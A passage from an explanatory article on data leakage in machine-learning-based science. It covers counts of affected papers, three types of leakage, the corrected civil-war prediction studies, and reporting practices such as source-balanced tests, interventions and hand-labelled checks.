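In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found that leakage affected 294 papers in 17 fields. The latest version of their running list, from May 2024, counts 648 papers in 30 fields and is on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website. The list draws on 41 papers that reported such errors, some of which reviewed a large part of their field's literature.

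| Field of the review | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 171 | 156 |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 |
| Political science | 12 | 4 |
| Neuroimaging | 122 | 18 |

The total includes only papers that somebody checked, so it is not an estimate of how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan call it "a vast underestimate" in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil. They suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers put more effort into checking each other's work. That seems likely, since a field with no reviews adds nothing to the count. Errors can also go unnoticed for years in prominent journals. A 2020 oncology paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered leakage in it, according to another AI Snake Oil post, *Introducing the REFORMS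 checklist for ML-based science*.

Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into three groups. In the first, researchers do not properly separate the training and test data, for example because the same patient appears in both. In the second, the model uses a feature it should not have, such as a stand-in for the answer. In the third, the test data differ from the cases the scientific claim is about.

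The second and third groups overlap with the Clever Hans effect. The border in the invented example is a feature the model should not use, and the test pages from the same two libraries did not represent the larger collection. A heatmap could reveal that kind of leakage, but it would be little help with the first group. If the same photograph of a horse is in both the training and the test data, the heatmap may correctly highlight the horse even though the model recognises the photograph only because it has memorised it.

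Research on civil wars includes examples of the first two groups. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Three of them mishandled missing values. One filled in the training and test data together, which can carry information from one to the other, and two reused a dataset that had been filled in this way. The fourth used features that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. They add that finding these errors required the data and code, not just the papers.

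### What a paper should report

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a model info sheet, a form in which they argue point by point that their results are free of leakage. *REFORMS*, a broader checklist from Princeton University for research that uses machine learning, is the consensus of 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and health research. Forms like these make false claims easier to spot, though they cannot prevent them. When a result depends on a model's scores, five more pieces of information would help readers judge whether the model used the right features.

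The first is a *stated expectation*, which the researchers should write down before looking at any explanations. For the astronomical tables, they could write that two pages are similar if they contain the same numbers, whatever their borders, typeface or layout.

The next step is a *source-balanced test*, in which the source of an input does not predict the right answer. In the invented example, half of the test pages with instruments and half of those without would have a border, so the border classifier would be right only 50% of the time. For the tables, the test set should contain the same table from several printers and several tables from the same printer. The paper should also give the results for each source separately.

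*Explanations for a random sample* show how often the model relies on the expected features, which a few selected examples cannot show. The sample should come from the cases that support the result, such as pairs of pages in the same cluster, and the paper should say how many explanations met the stated expectation. One expert can review sixty pairs. If all sixty rest on matching digits, it is unlikely that more than about 5% of the pairs in those clusters rest on something else, as long as the explanations are faithful.

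A paper should also include an *intervention*, ideally one that repeats the whole analysis on altered inputs. The historians in the example could crop the borders from all their scans and run the classifier again. It would flag no pages, and the doubling from 30% to 60% would disappear. For the tables, researchers could erase the borders, cluster the pages again and check whether Wittenberg still stands out. A change in that result would matter much more than changes in a few individual scores.

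The last item is a *hand-labelled check* on random samples, drawn separately from each group the study compares, such as each period in a trend or each city in a comparison of cities. The paper should report the estimate from the hand labels alone next to the corrected one, with standard errors for both. If the correction is large, or differs a lot between groups, the model's errors are related to what the study is trying to measure. The researchers then have a reason to look for the feature responsible, even if the corrected estimate is sound.
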